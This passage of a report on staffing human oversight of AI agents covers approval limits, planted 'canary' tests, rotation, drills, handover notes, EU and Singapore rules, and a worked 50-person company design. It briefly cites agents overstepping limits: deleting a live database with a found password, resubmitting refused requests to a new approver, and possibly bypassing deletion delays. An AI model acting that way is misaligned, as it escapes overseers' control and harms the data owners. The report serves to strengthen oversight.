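The display should state the consequence of an action, as the best prompt in Hossain and colleagues' experiment did. The order of information may also matter. According to Sterz and colleagues, people who see a system's answer first pay more attention to information that supports it. Having them think about the case before they see the answer seems to reduce this effect, but they like the system less.

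Overseers also need enough time for each decision. Nobody seems to have established how many approvals a person can handle in a day, but a company can calculate a limit from how long a careful decision takes. If it takes ten minutes, the limit is six an hour, and any further requests have to wait. The company also has to schedule that time. Passi and Singh object to treating oversight as "informal review added to an already full workload".

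Sterz and colleagues point out that accountability can improve oversight or weaken it. People who expect to explain their decisions may pay closer attention. But if they have to file a report only when they overrule the system, some will agree with it when they shouldn't. Asking for a one-line explanation of either decision would remove that difference. Companies should still count false alarms, because people in badly designed jobs may also overrule a system just to feel needed.

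### Fewer approvals, with more time for each

A company can reserve people's attention for the actions that most need it. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that publishes guidance for AI companies, lists three grounds for stronger controls: high stakes, irreversible outcomes, and tools that give the agent a wide reach. Deleting customer records is high-stakes and hard to reverse, so it needs more attention than editing a file in a sandbox, which is low-risk on all three grounds.

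Cutting the number of prompts isn't enough, as the people with standing rules in Yan's study showed. Approvers also have to spend the time saved on the remaining decisions. Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing all of its changes together, so that the approver can see how they relate. For the most consequential steps, the agent could offer a choice of alternatives instead of a single proposal to accept or reject. Both ideas are plausible, but there seems to be no published trial of either with agents.

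### Planted tests, as at airports

Airports test their X-ray screeners during ordinary work with threat image projection, software that adds a picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real bag. Once the screener has responded, the software reveals that the threat was fake and records the result. This gives the airport a detection rate and the screener feedback that real work almost never provides.

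Planted tests should also weaken the low-prevalence effect. In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues found that short periods with many targets and full feedback helped people keep a good threshold for reporting them later, when targets were rare. An approver could therefore start a shift with a few practice requests, half of them dangerous, and see the answers straight away.

Mitchell and colleagues propose planting known errors, which they call "canaries", in an agent's output. An overseer who misses one might get a break, a different task or more training. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers was in effect a very large planted test, but there seems to be no published evidence on routinely planting tests among real approvals. The tests have to resemble real dangers, or overseers will learn to recognise the tests. Software also has to prevent a planted action from being carried out if an overseer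 approves it.

### Rotation, drills and handover notes

European airport rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, followed by at least 10 minutes away from it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people overseeing agents also have breaks and work in shifts, and that they rotate between doing the same task with and without AI assistance.

Evidence for rotating overseers between monitoring and manual work comes from a flight-simulator experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996). Participants had to notice when an automated engine monitor failed while they did other flying tasks. They noticed few failures in the first 40 minutes. Some of them then did the monitoring by hand for 10 minutes, and afterwards they caught significantly more failures than those who had left it automated. An engineer who oversees database agents could similarly make one change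 by hand every week or two, which would also help them keep the skill.

A drill can test how people make decisions or whether a mechanism works. In a tabletop exercise, people talk through an imaginary emergency. In-Q-Tel (2026), a nonprofit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, runs a 60-minute role-play about a fictional AI failure. The exercise can reveal that two managers each thought the other would call the customers, but somebody has to press the stop button to find out whether it works. This is easy to test with agents because a five-minute pause usually does little harm.

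The best evidence for handover notes comes from hospitals. Starmer and colleagues (2014) introduced a structured handover between doctors' shifts at nine hospitals. Medical errors fell by 23% and preventable harm by 30%, across 10,740 admissions. The study compared the same hospitals before and after, without a control group, so other changes may have contributed. The case for handovers in overseeing agents is still strong, because OpenAI's leaders didn't learn of the message board in time. A note also helps when an agent resubmits a refused request after a shift change, because the next approver can see why a colleague refused it.

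### What Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi propose

Mitchell and colleagues group their remedies into six kinds. They took most of the remedies from research on automation and human-computer interaction, and they call for others to evaluate them.

| Kind of remedy | Example | Evidence with agents |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Overseers record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation | None known; some from other AI tools |
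| Decision design | Rules on what needs approval; automatic checks first | Mixed: standing rules did badly in Yan's study, automated reviewers did better than testers |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors; tracking whether reviews get shorter while approvals stay the same | One-off experiments only |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI | None known |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, rotation, shifts | None known |
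| Role design | Nobody approves work that they benefit from | None known |

Two of the monitoring ideas are new and don't seem to have been tried. One is to track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise, because a reviewer who has stopped asking questions has probably stopped reviewing. The other is to check whether an agent's writing gets more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires. This could show whether training on careless approvals is making agents harder to oversee, but it requires a decent way to measure tiredness.

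Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that monitoring overseers is workplace surveillance, and that a company could use the data against its staff. Overseers may also change their behaviour to score well. For example, an engineer whose manager checks review times can leave a request open without reading it, so that the review appears to take longer. Breaks, rotation and planted errors have the advantage of working even when overseers are too tired to recognise their own fatigue.

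### What to measure, and what happens when no one answers

The detection rate, the share of planted dangers that overseers catch, means little without the false-alarm rate. The equivalent measure for responders is the time to stop, from the first alert to the agent's last action. The slowest times are more informative than the average, which would hide one response as slow as OpenAI's on July 19 among a dozen quick ones in a year.

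The job design also has to cover times when no overseer responds. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), voluntary guidance from the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA, recommends a policy that sets responses to defined scenarios in advance, with software to enforce it. The simplest default for approvals is to let unanswered requests expire. If an alert goes unanswered for a few minutes, software can pause the agent. Work that is dangerous to leave half-finished should not start until there is a tested way to reverse it.

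### Do oversight jobs protect the public or the company?

Ben Green reviewed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people mostly can't do what such policies expect of them. Worse, the policies can legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can defend a bad algorithm by pointing to the official who checks its output. Green wants agencies to show, before they start using a system, that people can oversee it.

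Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence is mixed, since operators have caught automated errors in some studies and researchers are learning what helps them. This answers the claim that oversight can't work, but not the concern about legitimacy. Planted tests would supply the evidence Green asks for, as long as the company decides beforehand what its agents will lose if the result is bad. Otherwise, the company could report a 14% detection rate and change nothing.

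Madeleine Clare Elish's objection is that the person nearest to a failure can take the blame for it, which protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. She calls this a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. After the crash in Tempe, prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and got three years of probation. She had been distracted, but the NTSB had also faulted Uber's supervision of its operators.

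Sterz and colleagues argue that a person is morally responsible for an outcome only if they had causal power, epistemic access and self-control. A company that hasn't provided these can't fairly blame the overseer. People seem to sense this. In the experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who oversaw a drone without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to its crash than those who had one.

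But better job design can also make it easier to blame the overseer unfairly, because it names an approver and puts their authority in writing. The records should therefore also name whoever set the agent's permissions and the staffing, and preserve what the overseer could see at the time.

Passi and Singh make the broadest criticism, that companies treat users as the safety mechanism without giving them what they need to do the job. They note that OpenAI told users of its agent they were "always in control". They did their fieldwork with a team that tests coding agents in a computational biology laboratory. One hazard there was that an agent moving data between two programming languages, Python, which counts from zero, and MATLAB, which counts from one, could fail to adjust for the difference. Every label on a recording of a walking fly would then shift by one frame. The program would still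 run and the graph would look plausible, so a scientist who couldn't see the error would have no reason to press a stop button.

Passi and Singh argue against relying on the user alone, but they expect that agents will always need human oversight. They want the companies that build agents to let users click on part of a result and trace how the agent produced it. They want the companies that deploy agents to provide time, staff, authority and access to records. Their examples show how errors escape notice but don't establish how often this happens. Samir Passi also co-wrote the paper with Mitchell and Ghosh, so the agreement between the two works is weaker support than it would be if they had no author in common.

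Passi and Singh accept that their proposals would also slow agents down, but a company whose competitors skip the reviews may not accept the delay. Automated reviewers shorten it, but one with no more knowledge of flies than the agent would probably miss the shifted labels too.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act puts duties on providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them at work. Three of its articles concern the people who oversee these systems.

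| Article | Duty | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Providers and deployers support the AI literacy of their staff | February 2, 2025; softened on July 27, 2026 |
| 14 | Providers design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products |
| 26 | Deployers of high-risk systems assign competent overseers | The same dates as Article 14 |

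The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the dates when it amended the Act in July. Most of the high-risk duties would otherwise have started on August 2, 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. High-risk systems already on the market before the new dates fall under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030.

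Article 4 of the EU AI Act used to require companies to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they only have to take measures to support it, and don't have to guarantee "any specific level of AI literacy of any individual". *AI literacy*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that the Act prescribes no standard training, certificate or AI officer, but that a lack of literacy could count as a breach of a company's duty of care, especially if it leads to harm.

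Article 14 is more specific. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) summarises it, overseers should be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its outputs, and halt it safely with a stop button or something similar. They should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output too much. Wu and colleagues' survey of developers suggests that awareness alone doesn't help much.

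Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". The full text, in the European Commission's *Article 26*, also requires deployers to suspend a system if they have reason to think it presents a serious enough risk, and to keep its logs for at least six months. The July amendments left the sentence about overseers unchanged, according to the consolidated version in *Obligations of providers and deployers*. That sentence covers causal power, the ability to change what the system does, fairly well, but it sets no limit on workload and doesn't require anyone to measure whether overseers catch errors.

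Most coding agents probably fall outside Articles 14 and 26, which apply to high-risk uses such as recruitment, education, policing and critical infrastructure. An agent that ranks job applicants is covered, but for one that edits a shop's website, the main legal duty about staff is the softened Article 4.

Singapore's framework deals with agents directly. IMDA, the country's media and communications regulator, developed it, and the government published it on January 22, 2026 as a best-practice guide, according to the law firm CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos*. It advises companies to require human approval at significant points, such as high-stakes or irreversible actions, and to audit regularly whether the oversight still works. These audits are closer to what Green wants than anything in the three European articles, but they are voluntary.

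### A worked example: a software company with 50 employees

Suppose a company sells stock-control software to shops. It has 50 employees, 24 of them engineers, and agents write most of its code. Some agents also release new versions and change the structure of the live database. The numbers below are invented, but a company of this size could afford the design.

Software does as much of the work as possible:

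- Agents build and test on copies of the data, and a program searches their files every night for stray passwords.
- Agents that work on the live database can't delete anything immediately. Each deletion waits seven days.
- Backups are in an account with another hosting company, which no agent can reach, and a program restores one every night as a test.
- An automated reviewer checks every live action first. Nobody can overrule it if it blocks a change to backups, logs or the agents' own permissions.
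- Agents have access to live systems only from 9:00 to 17:00 on weekdays.

The restricted hours make the staffing affordable. Keeping one person at a desk day and night takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time jobs. At night the agents can keep working on copies, where a mistake wastes a few hours of work.

| Role | Who does it | Authority | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access owner | Three platform engineers | Grant agents access, with a second engineer checking each change | Office hours |
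| Approver | Ten senior engineers, one day each in turn | Approve or refuse changes to live systems, but never for their own project | Weekdays, 9:00 to 17:00 |
| Responder | Eight engineers, one week each in turn | Stop any agent without asking | Always, by phone |
| Restart decision | Head of engineering, with the responder | Let agents resume after reading a written account of the cause | Office hours |
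| Test keeper | One engineer who is never an approver | Plant tests and run drills | Three hours a week |

Any of the 50 employees may also press the stop button. Support staff often hear from customers before an alert goes out, and they shouldn't have to find an engineer first.

The approver gets about 12 requests a day, each with a sentence on its consequence and a tested way to reverse the change. Reviewing them takes about two hours, at ten minutes each. The company keeps half the approver's day free and limits requests to 20 a day. Requests still open at 17:00 expire. At the end of the day, the approver writes a short note on what they refused and why, and on anything odd they approved.

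If the responder doesn't answer a page within five minutes, software cancels the agents' credentials for the live systems. The company accepts that this will sometimes happen because the responder is in the shower.

Each week, the test keeper plants one dangerous request, such as a change that removes a database column the invoices still use, among the 60 real ones. If two in 1,000 real requests are dangerous, approvers see about six real dangers and 50 planted ones in 50 weeks. This raises the share of dangerous requests from 0.2% to about 1.8%, which is still low but gives every approver some practice.

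Suppose the approvers catch 45 of the 50 planted dangers. That is a detection rate of 90%, and the true rate is probably between 78% and 97%. If real dangers are no harder to spot than planted ones, about one gets past the approvers every 20 months, and the deletion delay and the backups have to limit the damage. Each approver sees only about five tests a year, which is too few to judge an individual, so managers see only the figure for the whole team. Approvers learn the result of each test immediately. The company has decided in advance that if the team catches fewer than 40, agents lose permission to make the kinds of change that approvers missed most often.

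The responder gets two unannounced drills a month, some of them at night. Each starts with a realistic alert, and the responder has ten minutes to stop every agent. The company needs 29 successful drills in a row to support a claimed failure rate of one in ten, which will take about 15 months at the earliest. Once a quarter, two engineers rebuild the whole service from a backup by hand, because the nightly program only checks that the data is readable. Once a year, the managers do a tabletop exercise that includes telling customers.

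All this takes roughly 28 hours a week, which is less than one full-time job. That excludes on-call duty, which the company needed anyway for ordinary outages.

If one of the company's agents found a powerful password and deleted the live database, as happened at PocketOS, the seven-day delay should save the data without anyone's help. If the password bypassed the delay, somebody would have to restore the backup, which the company's engineers have practised. The design is weaker against a mistaken belief that everyone shares. If the platform engineers and the approvers all think an old table is unused, it will be deleted, and the company will have seven days to hear from a customer who needs it.

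The agents may well make twice as many live changes within a year. The approver would then receive 24 requests a day, above the limit of 20. The company could pay for a second approver, let the automated reviewer decide more requests alone, or slow the agents down. It could also raise the limit to 30, which would add no immediate expense but would leave each approver less time to notice a dangerous request.
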